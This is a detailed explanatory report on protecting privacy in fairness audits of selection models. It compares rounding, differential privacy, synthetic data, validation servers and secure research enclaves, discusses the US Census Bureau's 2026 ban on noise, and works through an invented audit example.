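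Other products follow their own timetables. The Census Bureau's acting director says in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* that most economic indicators already rely on suppression and will not change. The Bureau is looking for a new method for County Business Patterns, which counts firms and employees by industry and county. EIG's *a new threat to economic data* suggests that without noise the agencies might be able to publish the number of brewery employees only for whole states. That would stop a brewery owner from working out a rival's staff numbers, but it would be of little use to anyone planning a brewery in a particular county.

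The Bureau will keep adding noise to one set of job statistics, built from state unemployment-insurance records, until it has revised its data-sharing agreements with the dozen or so states that require noise. Statistics it has already published stay as they are. The order also exempts studies by outside researchers in the Bureau's secure research centres, and Brookings' *What's the noise?* adds that some synthetic research files remain exempt.

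The 2030 census is the hardest case. The Bureau had planned it assuming it could use noise, and had listed ten candidate methods for protecting block population counts, according to its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*. It now plans to publish a trial dataset in mid-2027 and, Hart reports, to use public comments to make decisions in 2028.

The 1980 census was the last to produce figures for drawing voting districts without adding noise to them. Those figures had less detail on race, gave no separate count of people of voting age and included block-level data only for some areas. Even then, the Bureau was unsure which method to use to prevent disclosure. In *Suppression vs. Random Rounding Disclosure-Avoidance Alternatives* (1978), written to prepare for that census, it compared suppression with random rounding and accepted that no agency can reasonably prevent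 every disclosure.

### Trust, detail and small places

The order gives no reason for the ban. Census officials defended it in August at the Joint Statistical Meetings, the main American statistics conference, mostly on grounds of trust. They said noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain. Users can see where an agency has rounded or withheld a figure, and can allow for it. George Cook, the acting director, said the order was meant to state that the Bureau will "disseminate more or less what it's collected". According to Jarosz and colleagues, the officials supported their arguments with anecdotes, not research.

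The argument about visibility is strong against the secret swapping used in earlier censuses but weaker against differential privacy, because the Bureau published the details of that method. Still, most people who look up a town's population will never read those details, whereas anyone can understand rounding to the nearest 10.

Ordinary rounding has a further advantage in an audit because it gives the same answer every time, so an auditor who later sees the records can check it. An organisation that adds noise can redraw the random numbers until it gets a result it likes.

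BEA's experience offers some practical support for the order. The agency was about to adopt noise when the ban came, switched to grouping and rounding, and says this lets it publish more data. It is apparently comparing these methods with withholding figures, so its experience shows that they can be better than withholding, but not that they are better than adding noise.

The critics' main objection is that detail will disappear. Officials say they interpret the confidentiality law as before and still consider reconstruction unacceptable. If protection stays the same and noise is unavailable, the Bureau has to publish less about small places and groups. Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the session, said: "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable." Quinterno notes that 59% of North Carolina's towns and cities have no more than 2,500 residents. In Kansas, 33 counties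 have fewer than 4,000, according to APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), a briefing from an association of data users. According to the same briefing, some data might be published only for larger areas, or in age groups too broad for planning schools.

### Rounding compared with noise

The Census Bureau says the new policy is meant to address concerns that noise made its statistics less accurate. APDU replies that newer methods are often more accurate than rounding. The invented audit shows that both can be right, depending on how many figures the organisation publishes and how readers use them.

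For the subgroup, noise at an epsilon of 1 stays within 3 people 95% of the time. If the subgroup's size of 40 is public, that puts the selection rate between about 18% and 33%, while rounding to the nearest 10 puts it between 12.5% and 37.5%. The noisy figure is more precise, but only rounding gives limits that are certain to hold.

The table extends the comparison to the breakdown by office, sex, age and origin, which has 5,000 cells and an average of about one selected applicant per cell. The figures in the first column hold if every final digit is equally likely. The second column shows the typical error in the sum of all the cells, whose true total is 4,800.

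| Method | Average error in one count | Typical error in the sum of 5,000 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest 10 | 2.5 people | nearly 4,800 |
| Probabilistic rounding to a multiple of 10 | 3.3 people | about 200 |
| Noise, one table at an epsilon of 1 | 1 person | about 100 |
| Noise, 20 overlapping tables sharing an epsilon of 1 | 20 people | about 2,000 |

Ordinary rounding does badly in the second column because it turns almost every small cell into 0, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out. The organisation can avoid this by publishing the total as a separate rounded figure, which would be off by at most 5, but it would have to foresee every total that auditors might need. With noise, auditors can compute totals that nobody planned for and calculate the error.

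Rounding is more accurate than noise when an organisation publishes many overlapping tables, because rounding error doesn't grow with the number of tables. With a total epsilon of 1, noise becomes less accurate than rounding to the nearest 10 once three or more tables share the budget. This is the best argument that a ban on noise can make published figures more accurate. However, the noise grows to keep a fixed limit on what all the tables together reveal, and rounding has no such limit.

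### Recovering counts from rounded tables

Rounding can fail to protect someone even in a single table. Suppose a reader knows that the model selected 14 other members of a group and wants to know whether it selected the last one. If the organisation rounds counts to the nearest 10, with 5s rounded up, the table will show 10 if the model rejected her and 20 if it selected her, so the reader learns the answer for certain. If the model had selected 12 others, the table would show 10 either way and the reader would learn nothing, so her protection depends on the last digit of the count. With noise at an epsilon of 1, the reader's confidence could rise from 50% to at most 73% in either case.

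Several rounded figures together can also reveal exact ones. Suppose a table rounded to the nearest 10 shows 0 selected applicants in each of four offices but a total of 20. A zero means at most 4 people, so the four offices together selected at most 16. A total of 20 means at least 15. The model must therefore have selected exactly 4 people in at least three of the offices, and 3 or 4 in the other. Quinterno mentions as separate drawbacks that rounding protects small counts poorly and that rounded figures do not add up to their totals, but in this example the mismatch with the total reveals the small counts.

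The privacy blogger Ted points out in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the equations behind a reconstruction are far easier to solve when every figure is accurate. Ted thinks coarsening and suppression work only for a small number of statistics that are already coarse, and therefore predicts that future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or "incredibly unsafe". That prediction seems too sweeping for a national survey that reports on places of 65,000 people, but it fits the 2010 block tables well, since subtraction alone could recover many of their records. According to Hart, the Bureau has yet to say what method will replace formal privacy accounting. Without such a method, nobody outside the Bureau can tell how close a set of rounded tables comes to exposing someone.

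### What merged groups conceal

A coarse table is enough to establish the 10-point gap between groups A and B, and it carries little risk because it contains only a few large counts. An auditor who needs nothing else may well prefer rounding to noise, since she can explain it to a court in one sentence. She should ask for the counts rather than the percentages, so she can calculate how far rounding could have moved each rate.

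Merging groups does more damage than rounding counts, because opposite gaps can cancel. Suppose group B contains a second subgroup of 40 people, of whom the model selected 22, or 55%. If the organisation merges the two subgroups to protect their members, the table shows 32 selected out of 80, or 40%. That is exactly the rate for group B as a whole, so the table hides that one subgroup's rate is 15 points lower and the other's is 15 points higher. In the earlier examples, the auditor could at least see that rounding had made the subgroup's rate uncertain, but the merged figure gives her no reason to suspect a gap.

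The same cancellation can spoil the proxies that auditors build from census tables. In the earlier example, an applicant's postcode raised the estimated chance that she belongs to group B from 30% to 68%. If the statistical agency merges that postcode with a neighbouring one that has the opposite pattern, the combined area holds the same share of each group's members. Her address then no longer helps predict her group, and the estimate falls back to 30%.

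American auditors could also lose census data on race and ethnicity. Georgetown CCF's *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* reports that the administration is circulating a draft rule that would remove both from the main census form, and Jarosz and colleagues say that leaked plans cite the ban on noise as a reason. Auditors would then have to rely on surveys such as the American Community Survey, which reach only a sample of households and provide little information about any one neighbourhood.

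The audited organisation usually decides which groups to merge, and it can choose after seeing which combination looks best. The auditor can prevent this by agreeing the groups, the rounding and any threshold with the organisation before either sees the results. If a group is too small to publish, someone the auditor trusts can still compare its rate with those of the other groups before the merger and report whether the merged figure hides a large difference.

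## Synthetic data in place of real records

An auditor can use rounded or noisy tables to answer only the questions that someone planned for. To define her own groups, or to search for a harmed group that nobody suspects, she needs a row for each person. Synthetic data, which are artificial records drawn from a statistical model fitted to the real ones, are meant to give her those rows without exposing anyone. Every value in fully synthetic data comes from the model. In partly synthetic data, the publisher replaces only some values, such as income or health, and leaves the rest as reported.

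### How a generator makes records

A generator often builds a record one characteristic at a time, and each draw depends on the earlier ones. For an audit with three characteristics, the model is

P(group, qualified, decision) = P(group) × P(qualified | group) × P(decision | group, qualified).

Suppose that 800 of the 2,000 people in group B were qualified. The generator estimates the three parts of the formula from the real records, then creates each new member of group B in three draws:

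1. It assigns the applicant to group B, which has a probability of 20%.
2. It makes her qualified with a probability of 40%.
3. It selects her with a probability of 80% if she is qualified and 13.3% if she is not.

It does the same for group A, using that group's rates. Among 10,000 artificial applicants, the selection rates are close to the real 50% and 40%, but no artificial applicant corresponds to a real one.

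Real files can have hundreds of columns, so a generator cannot estimate every combination, and someone has to decide which characteristics to use in predicting each new one. Freiman, Totty and Dajani, in *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey*, describe how they did this in a prototype they built at the US Census Bureau. They draw each record's location from the real locations. For the next characteristic, they fit a decision tree, which sorts the real records into small sets using yes-or-no questions about the characteristics already drawn. They draw a value at random from the set that matches the artificial record, then move on to the next characteristic. They model a few characteristics of household members, such as the ages of spouses, jointly because separate draws would produce implausible families.

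### Why artificial records can still expose people

A generator can be so detailed that it reproduces real people's records. Suppose it estimates the decision separately for each of the 5,000 combinations of office, sex, age band and origin in the invented audit. Many combinations contain only one applicant. If the real model rejected her, the generator rejects every artificial applicant with her characteristics, and a reader who knows her can infer that she was rejected. Stanley and Totty make the same point in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research* about synthetic data that match the originals too closely. In their experience with large surveys, though, excessive accuracy has not yet been a problem.

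Differential privacy limits this risk. The publisher adds noise to the counts from which it estimates the model, and can then draw any number of records from the model without using more of the privacy budget. The 2020 census program worked much like this when it turned noisy counts into one artificial record per person. As with tables, noise at an epsilon of 1 would swamp the counts for combinations of characteristics shared by only one or two people, so the generator has to rely on a few coarser tables and fill in the rest by assumption.

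Without differential privacy, the publisher has to test for leaks. Freiman and colleagues simulated an attacker who matches the real survey records to files containing names. They generated synthetic data once with the households this attacker could identify and once without them, and measured the share of those households that had a similar artificial record each time. In the three states they tested, the two shares differed by at most 1.1 percentage points statewide and 2.5 points for smaller areas. A similar artificial record is therefore weak evidence that a real person with those characteristics took part in the survey. But the test measures an average, so it could miss a few people whose records do leak.

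### How a generator can erase the gap

In an audit, synthetic data are most likely to fail on the relationship the auditor wants to measure. If the generator draws each decision independently of group, it applies the overall selection rate of 48% (4,800 out of 10,000) to both groups. The 10-point gap between A and B disappears, even though the number of applicants, the size of each group and the total number selected all look right.

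A more careful generator can produce the same error, for example if it predicts the decision from whether the applicant is qualified but leaves out the applicant's group. The table uses the two earlier assumptions about how many people in group B were qualified.

| How the generator draws the decision | Rate, A | Rate, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From group and qualification | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
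| From qualification alone, 800 qualified in B | 49.2% | 43.1% | 6.2 points |
| From qualification alone, 1,000 qualified in B | 48% | 48% | none |
| From the overall rate | 48% | 48% | none |

When group B has 1,000 qualified people, the real model rejects 36% of them, compared with 20% of qualified people in group A. The synthetic file shows 23.2% for both groups, so the gap disappears in the case where the model treats equally qualified people most differently.

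Generating more artificial records doesn't correct the error. With 10,000 artificial applicants, the auditor would report a gap of zero, give or take 2.4 points. With a million, she would still wrongly report zero, but with a margin of only 0.2 points.

The auditor could instead submit the artificial applicants to the real model. The model's decisions would then be genuine, but the gap between groups would be accurate only if the generator had preserved how the groups differ in every input that affects them.

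Even a good generator would make the figures for the subgroup of 40 less accurate. A decision tree that never forms sets of fewer than 50 people has to merge the subgroup with others. If it merged the subgroup with the rest of group B, the subgroup's selection rate would rise from 25% to about 40%. A generator that had the rate exactly right would still draw 40 new outcomes at random, so the rate in the file could easily be anywhere from 12% to 38%. Publishers often release several files drawn from the same model so that users can reduce this random error by averaging across them.

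### A synthetic survey with real tax records behind it

The Census Bureau created the first version of its SIPP Synthetic Beta in 2003. SIPP, the Survey of Income and Program Participation, follows American households' incomes and benefits. The Bureau linked it to tax and social security records, which made the file too sensitive to publish, so it replaced the values with ones generated by regression models, one variable after another. As of 2015, the file still contained people's real gender and the real links between spouses, according to *Usage and outcomes of the Synthetic Data Server* (Vilhuber and Abowd, 2015), a preliminary report on the server through which researchers used the file. Version 7, released in 2018, is fully synthetic.

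Stanley and Totty, who work at the Bureau, ran the same analyses on the synthetic and confidential files, both of which cover about 783,000 people. The synthetic file did well on simple descriptions, with half of the figures such as means, medians and counts falling within 8% of the confidential ones. For regression results, which measure how one variable is related to others, the median error was 24%, or 12% when one study of disability insurance was excluded.

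They also checked whether a researcher would have drawn the same conclusion from both files about whether a relationship exists and in which direction it runs. The conclusions matched for 59 of 94 regression results, or 63%. In 31 of the other 35 cases, a relationship was statistically significant in the confidential data but not in the synthetic data. Two relationships were significant only in the synthetic data, and two reversed direction. In an audit, nearly all these errors would therefore favour the audited organisation.

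Confidence intervals from the synthetic file contained the confidential estimate only 35% of the time, even though they were about twice as wide as those from the confidential file. The usual formulas for these intervals account for the randomness of the draws but not for a relationship that the generator left out.

Results were worst when the researchers added outside data after the synthesis. The generator had not used those data, so the synthetic and confidential results were virtually unrelated. An auditor would have the same problem if she received synthetic records of applicants and guessed their race from the racial make-up of their postcodes.

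Stanley and Totty nevertheless judge that the file performs quite well, and they think newer methods can be at least as accurate. Results from the American Community Survey prototype support this view. Freiman and colleagues tested about 1,700 regression-type statistics. Researchers cannot calculate almost 300 of these from the survey's existing public sample, because the Bureau groups or caps some values there. On the rest, the synthetic data led to the same conclusion as the internal data 90% of the time, compared with 94% for the public sample. The 90% is a large improvement on 63%, although the two studies tested different statistics. An auditor would still want to know how many of the remaining 10% were real differences that the synthetic data failed to show.

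On its web page *Synthetic SIPP Data*, the U.S. Census Bureau strongly urges researchers not to publish results from the synthetic file until the Bureau has checked them against the confidential records. Without that check, the three agencies behind the file "make no guarantee of the validity" of the data for any research purpose.

### A synthetic file of businesses

The Bureau gives the same warning about its Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database (SynLBD), which researchers have used since 2011. The database follows individual workplaces over time. According to Vilhuber and Abowd, the Bureau used each workplace's industry to model its employment, payroll, opening and closing years, and whether it belonged to a larger firm. The file left out location and details of the parent firm. Of 100 applications to use it, the Bureau rejected 21 because the data could not answer the research question,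 including 11 that needed location data.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Analytic Validity* says that nobody has been able to check all the possible relationships in the synthetic file. Vilhuber and Abowd checked some of them by repeating four sets of analyses that users had asked the Bureau to run on the real data. They measured how much the confidence intervals from the synthetic and real data overlapped, where 1 means the intervals coincide. The averages were 0.10, 0.16, 0.22 and 0.87. The synthetic file therefore worked well for one project and poorly for the other three, and the users could not have known which without the real data.

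Synthetic data generators tend to smooth out sharp breaks in the real data, as the Census Bureau's synthetic SIPP file shows. The economists Bertrand, Kamenica and Pan were studying how much of a couple's income the wife earns. In several datasets, the number of couples dropped sharply at the point where the wife starts to earn more than her husband. The drop was missing from the synthetic file but appeared when the Bureau ran the same program on the confidential records. This matters for audits because many decision systems use a cut-off. The Dutch student-grant formula, for example, rated students as high risk if they scored above 60.

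### Validation servers

The economists got the right answer from a validation server, a service that reruns on the real data an analysis written on synthetic data. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, a researcher who wants to use the SIPP service goes through these steps:

1. She applies with a short description of her project. The Bureau considers only whether the file contains the variables she needs, and generally expects to approve an application within five working days.
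2. She downloads the synthetic files and writes her program in SAS or Stata, two statistical packages.
3. Once the program runs without errors, she sends it to the Bureau with her synthetic results and a memo listing the output she wants.
4. Staff run the program on the confidential file and return it to her if it fails.
5. Staff check the output for disclosure, including rounding and small samples, and email her the results they approve.

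Simple requests can take as little as seven working days, but the U.S. Census Bureau processes uploads only twice a month and promises no deadline. For the business file, the Bureau's *Validating Results* warns of "large delays" because of limited resources. Stanley and Totty, who used to support the SIPP service, say staff vetted and ran the code by hand, and programs often broke because of missing files or different software versions. They think the Bureau could automate much of this, for instance by having researchers submit a program packaged with everything it needs to run.

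Vilhuber and Abowd found that by August 2015, only 5 of the 79 projects using the business file had requested validation, and that three of those five had asked for more output than the disclosure rules allowed. Some of the other 74 may never have meant to publish. Still, an auditor's client or a journalist on a deadline might accept the synthetic result without asking for validation.

Officially, the Bureau still invites requests to use the SIPP service, under an application process introduced in July 2024 and instructions last revised in July 2025. Brookings lists the synthetic file and its validation process among the exemptions from the 2026 ban on noise, although the Bureau generally counts synthetic data as noise. But the data are ageing, since the newest group of households entered the survey in 2008 and the tax records end in 2014. Bureau researchers are also studying a validation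 server for the American Community Survey, which would run users' code on a lightly altered version of the real records. The Tax Policy Center's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* suggests that such a service could partly replace the detail lost to the ban, if the order permits it.

A validation server still carries a risk of disclosure, because every result it returns is a real statistic, and an auditor can subtract one from another as she can with published tables. Stanley and Totty mention a weaker service, called verification, that reports only how close the synthetic result is to the real one. This reveals less information about the real data, but still reveals some.

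The server's operator also has to be honest, so a regulator or statistical agency would be a better host than the audited organisation.

### The Oxford simulations

Zaccour and colleagues, at Oxford, tested how an audit changes when the auditor receives synthetic or otherwise reduced data. They used two public American datasets, one covering 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and the other covering 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. They trained a model on 70% of each dataset and kept 30% for the audit. The Georgia model predicted reoffending, and the New York model predicted public health insurance coverage. The audit compared how each model treated White people with how it treated Black people in Georgia and Black or Native American people in New York.

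Both models had fairly small gaps, so the team added versions with a very large gap by reassigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group.

The simulated auditor had one of three levels of access: a confusion matrix for each group, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. In the last case, the auditor knew the type and settings of the organisation's model and trained a separate copy.

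The researchers then degraded the data in five ways. They reduced the sample, removed some of the model's inputs, deleted values for the disadvantaged group only, added noise to the confusion matrices, or replaced the records with synthetic ones. They repeated the experiments on 100 random splits of the data and compared the results with an audit of the complete data.

They judged each audit by whether the auditor would reach the correct verdict, meaning that she finds a gap where there is one and names the right group, and by how many of her estimates fell inside the baseline's 95% confidence interval. The table gives the second measure for a mild and a severe version of each loss, averaged over both datasets, both sizes of gap and three fairness metrics. Where the auditor had individual records, those records included the model's outputs.

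| Loss of data | Mild version | Severe version |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in tables, full sample | 95% (epsilon 0.1) | 40% (epsilon 0.01) |
| Noise in tables, 1,000 people | 18% (epsilon 0.1) | 4% (epsilon 0.01) |
| Smaller sample | 68% (30% of records kept) | 22% (3% kept) |
| Missing inputs | 60% (1 of 18 removed) | 15% (12 removed) |
| Missing values in one group | 72% (1% deleted) | 6% (20% deleted) |
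| Synthetic records | 9% (best generator) | 4% (worst generator) |

Noisy tables usually led to the correct verdict. With the full samples, the noise caused problems only when epsilon was below 0.05. With 1,000 people, the auditor needed an epsilon of about 0.5.

A correct verdict can come with a poor estimate, however. With 1,000 people and an epsilon of 1, a wrong verdict was very unlikely, but only 20% to 65% of the estimates fell inside the baseline interval, depending on the dataset and the gap. The small sample caused most of this inaccuracy. In the New York data, estimates from the exact records of about 2,000 people did no better, with 20% to 23% inside the interval.

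The invented audit shows why the two measures can give different results. Its full data put the gap between 7.6 and 12.4 points. If the auditor receives a random tenth of the records, she has a more than 99% chance of finding that group B does worse, but only about a 50% chance that her estimate will fall inside that range. Such a sample is enough to decide whether to investigate, but not to calculate compensation or apply a four-fifths test. Small samples can also give the wrong direction when the true gap is modest. In the Georgia data, where the gap was 7 points, this happened in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500.

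An auditor who had to train her own copy of the model could still get reliable results from complete data, but she needed far more records. In Georgia, she would have needed about 160% more records than the baseline audit for 90% of her estimates to fall inside the interval.

Synthetic records did worst by a wide margin. The team tried four general-purpose generators. One was based on correlations between variables, and two used neural networks trained to produce records that a second network could not distinguish from real ones. The fourth, PrivBayes, links each variable to a few others and adds noise to satisfy differential privacy. All four understated every real gap. When the gap was large, almost no estimate fell inside the baseline interval. Estimates from PrivBayes records always suggested that the model treated the groups equally, and their intervals were the same whether the true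 gap was small or large.

Zaccour and colleagues conclude that synthetic data should not replace real data in tests of fairness. Their experiment is strong evidence against giving an auditor data from a standard generator, which some auditing frameworks propose, but weaker evidence against using a generator designed for a particular audit.

### Generators built to keep the gap

*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a design. The auditor tells the organisation which group she is interested in and how many records she wants. The organisation runs its model on its own data, produces a protected version of the results and sends it to her. She calculates the gap from that file and never queries the model.

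In one version, the organisation scrambles the real records. It keeps each value with probability

p = e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1),

where k is the number of possible values, and otherwise replaces it with a different one. For a yes-or-no decision and an epsilon of 1, p is 73%. If the organisation scrambled only the decisions in the invented audit, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 4.6. The auditor knows p, so she can divide by 2p − 1, or 0.46, to recover the 10 points, but her margin of error grows from 2.4 points to 5.3. The same privacy budget spent on noise in a table would have cost her almost nothing. P2NIA scrambles every column, which needs more noise still.

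The other versions use two differentially private generators, MST and AIM. Both measure a set of small tables with added noise, then draw records that match those tables as closely as possible. The researchers set both to include every table that links group, true outcome and decision, plus tables for 12 other randomly chosen pairs of variables. The generators therefore always measure the relationship under audit, which PrivBayes apparently omitted.

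They tested all three versions on two sets of American census data, with models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. At an epsilon of 10, the synthetic records gave estimates close to the true gap on three measures of fairness, even with modest samples. For comparison, they simulated an auditor who queries the model with made-up people, and her estimates settled on the wrong value. But she drew each characteristic at random from its possible values, which a competent auditor would not do.

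A more realistic comparison in the same paper supports the idea better. An auditor who tested a Californian income model on real people from another state would have misjudged the gap between men and women by about 13 points on average, when the true gap was 1 point.

The main results offer weak privacy, since an epsilon of 10 lets the odds about a person change by a factor of about 22,000. Errors grew as the researchers lowered epsilon, and the two synthetic versions became unstable at intermediate values on the larger dataset.

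It is also unclear what the artificial records add. If the auditor has to name the group in advance, and the generator works from a noisy table of group, outcome and decision, the organisation could send her that eight-cell table instead. She could use it to calculate every gap that P2NIA guarantees. Auditors need records to look for gaps that nobody named, which the guarantee doesn't cover. In the invented audit, a generator told to preserve the gap between groups A and B could still give the subgroup of 40 the same 40% rate as everyone else in group B.

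P2NIA also assumes that the organisation is honest. A dishonest organisation could make the file look fair when it applies the model, fits the generator or draws the records.

### Writing code and producing evidence

These weaknesses matter little if the auditor uses the synthetic file only to write and test her program. She needs the right columns, categories and formats, and missing values like those in the real records. She will still find that her program crashes on a blank date of birth, even if the file gives both groups a selection rate of 48%. The organisation can deliberately leave out the link between group and decision, which reduces the risk of exposing anyone. Hart notes that the 2026 ban on noise still allows this use.

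Stanley and Totty think that writing the program before seeing real results also makes it harder to hunt for a striking one. They compare it to a pre-analysis plan, in which researchers commit to their methods in advance. But this commits only the auditor. The organisation can still dispute her methods once it has run her program and knows the answer, so both sides should agree on the program before the organisation runs it on the real data.

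Synthetic data generators weaken relationships far more often than they invent them. An auditor who finds a gap in a synthetic file therefore has good reason to ask for the real records, but finding no gap is not grounds for clearing the model. An auditor who has only synthetic data should at least ask which relationships the generator modelled, since any others may have disappeared.

Some researchers have used synthetic data while they waited for real records. When Vilhuber and Abowd looked up 106 users of the synthetic files in 2014, three had since gained access to confidential records in the Bureau's secure research centres. Six more were still waiting for approval, an average of 516 days after starting work on the synthetic data.

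## Secure research enclaves: bringing approved people to the data

The secure research centres those users were waiting to enter are research enclaves, which are supervised facilities, physical or remote, where approved people analyse confidential records and only checked results leave. (A hardware enclave, by contrast, is a protected part of a computer chip.) Inside, an auditor works with the real records and can follow up anything odd she finds. The host protects people's privacy by controlling who enters, what they do there and what they take away.

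### The Five Safes

Many statistical agencies organise these controls with the Five Safes, a framework that Britain's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. It splits the decision to give access into five parts.

| Part | What the host has to decide | In the invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a lawful and worthwhile use of the data? | Does testing a selection model for discrimination qualify? |
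| Safe people | Will these users follow the rules? | Does the auditor have the skills, and does she work for a rival? |
| Safe settings | Where and on what equipment may they work? | A guarded room, or her own office? |
| Safe data | How much detail do they need? | Names can go, but origin and office have to stay |
| Safe outputs | Which results may leave? | Can she publish that the model selected 10 of the 40? |

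Strict controls in one part of the framework allow looser ones in another. A host that vets the auditor and locks down her computer can let her see records that it would never put online. But the framework doesn't specify how much protection is enough. If the host is the audited organisation, it can use any of the five decisions to stop an unwelcome audit.

### One project in the American centres

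The US Census Bureau operates 37 Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, according to its *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*. Most are on university campuses or inside Federal Reserve Banks. Suppose the auditor wants to use one to link the 10,000 applicants to their race in census records.

The researcher drafts a proposal with the centre's administrator and submits it through the Standard Application Process, a common application for 16 statistical agencies. She has to show that she cannot answer her question with public data and that the project will mainly benefit the U.S. Census Bureau's programmes. The Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) list 13 acceptable benefits, such as improving the quality of its data or producing new estimates about a population.

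An audit could meet that requirement, but the Bureau also prohibits using its records for "legal, regulatory, or commercial purposes". It expects proposals to make no specific policy recommendations, and it may turn down proposals that involve sensitive topics or populations. It would reject a proposal to help a regulator build a case against an employer but might accept an academic study of the same gap, as the test of a credit score on linked census records suggests.

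The Bureau takes up to 12 weeks to decide. Across all the agencies, reviews took an average of 53 days in 2025 for data from one agency and 129 days for data from several, according to NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026). (NCSES is the statistical agency that manages the process.)

After approval, the auditor applies for Special Sworn Status, which makes her subject to the same secrecy law as U.S. Census Bureau employees. The Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* tells applicants to allow three to four months for fingerprinting, a background check and an interview. She must belong to an American institution and have lived in the United States for three of the past five years. She takes an oath that binds her for life, and breaking it can bring five years in prison and a fine of $250,000.

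Bureau staff then link the applicant file to the census records. This costs at least $25,000 per dataset. Every owner of the data has to sign an agreement first, so an audited company can block the project by refusing.

At the U.S. Census Bureau's secure enclaves, a researcher works at a terminal that has no hard drive or internet connection, and the records stay on the Bureau's servers. The Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) prohibits her from taking out handwritten notes, looking up records out of curiosity, or telling a colleague outside whether a result was positive or negative.

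When a researcher has results to release, she submits them with the number of people each figure is based on. Under the U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), the centre's administrator reviews the request first, then a disclosure officer approves it or takes it to the Disclosure Review Board. This usually takes about six weeks, and the Bureau then emails her the approved files.

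With an average review, these steps take six or seven months, not counting drafting the proposal, linking the files and doing the analysis. A company may well have replaced its model by then.

The Census Bureau does not charge researchers directly, but the centres may charge for access. The National Center for Health Statistics charges at least $3,000 per project and may add $1,800 for a sworn-status application, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees*. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis expected to charge $7,744 for a project's first year and about $2,000 for each later year.

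### The British system

Britain's system is open to a wider range of projects. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, the UK Statistics Authority accredits researchers, their projects and the facilities that hold the data. Researchers need a relevant degree or equivalent experience and must complete a training course. Projects must serve the public interest, a test that an audit can meet more easily than a requirement to benefit a census bureau. Many researchers connect from their own organisation's offices. Neither country gives outsiders a right to the records, whereas EU law gives vetted researchers a legal route to some data held by large online platforms.

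Britain and the United States also differ in how they check results. British facilities tend to treat numerical limits as a starting point. A trained checker can release a figure below the limit if the researcher shows that it is safe and important, and can refuse one above it. The UK Data Service's *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* has separate guidance for 18 kinds of result, from histograms to survival curves. American checkers also use judgement, but they work from more detailed fixed rules.

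### Minimum counts and dominance

Output checking means reviewing results before they leave a protected setting to make sure they don't disclose confidential information. The most common rule sets a minimum number of people behind each figure. In a 2023 handbook on its methods, the U.S. Census Bureau sets a basic minimum of three people and adds stricter rules for publishing counts. Researchers must report any count below 15 only as "N < 15" and withhold rates based on it. They round counts from 15 to 99 to the nearest 10, and larger counts more coarsely.

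If these rules applied to the invented audit, its main finding would pass unchanged, but the subgroup's rate would not.

| | What the auditor sees | What she could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4,000 of 8,000 selected (50%) | 4,000 of 8,000 selected (50%) |
| Group B | 800 of 2,000 selected (40%) | 800 of 2,000 selected (40%) |
| Subgroup | 10 of 40 selected (25%) | Fewer than 15 of about 40 selected, no rate |

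A limit of 10 is common in British facilities, and there the same figure could pass.

Dominance rules protect large contributors to a total, which matters mostly for data on businesses. Suppose three firms have sales of 100, 60 and 5, and a table gives the total of 165. The second firm can subtract its own 60 and learn that the largest firm sells at most 105, which is within 5% of the truth. Under the Bureau's p% rule, a total is safe only if

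total − largest − second largest ≥ p% of the largest.

Here the left side is 5. If p were 10, the right side would be 10 and the total would fail. The Bureau keeps the real value of p secret because knowing it would help an attacker. An auditor who compares total lending to different firms, for example, needs such a rule. The rule has little effect on counts of applicants, since each person adds only one.

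Checkers also look for groups that a reader could isolate by subtraction, as with published tables. The Bureau adds up all the estimates a project has released from the same sample and sends the request to the Board if the total exceeds 5,000, or one for every 30 people. For 10,000 applicants, the second limit is 333 estimates, which the breakdown into 5,000 combinations of office, sex, age and origin would far exceed. A corrected version of an earlier figure counts again, so an auditor should finish checking her program before she requests any numbers.

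### Where fixed rules fall short

A regression can reveal the same information as a forbidden table. Suppose the auditor runs a linear regression within group B that predicts selection only from whether an applicant belongs to the subgroup. The intercept is 0.4031, the selection rate for the rest of group B. The coefficient for the subgroup is −0.1531. Adding the two gives 0.25, the subgroup's exact selection rate, which she may not publish.

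The regression is based on four groups of people: 10 and 790 who were selected, and 30 and 1,170 who were rejected. All four exceed the basic minimum of three, so a checker who applied only that rule would approve the regression. A trained checker would recognise the table behind it. This matters because the Bureau wants most results from its centres to be regressions and limits the number of tables, while an audit usually consists of tables.

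Relying on judgement also has drawbacks, because two checkers may decide differently and an auditor can't be sure in advance which findings she will be able to publish. Fixed rules are more predictable and give a company that dislikes a finding less room to influence the decision. The best arrangement for an audit is probably to publish limits and have someone independent of the company decide on any exception and explain why.

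### Releasing a trained model

An auditor may also want to export a model she trained inside the enclave. For example, she could use the applicants' true origins to build a better surname-and-postcode proxy and share it with other auditors. If only one applicant has a certain surname and that applicant belongs to the subgroup, the model may assign the surname to the subgroup with near certainty, so anyone who enters it learns that applicant's origin.

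How much a model reveals depends on its type. A nearest-neighbour model classifies new cases by comparing them with stored training records, so releasing the model means releasing the records. A decision tree can have a branch that contains only one person. A neural network holds no list of records, but it often gives more confident answers about people in its training data. An attacker can use that difference to guess whether someone was in the data (membership inference). If the training data contained only members of the subgroup, a correct guess would reveal the person's origin.

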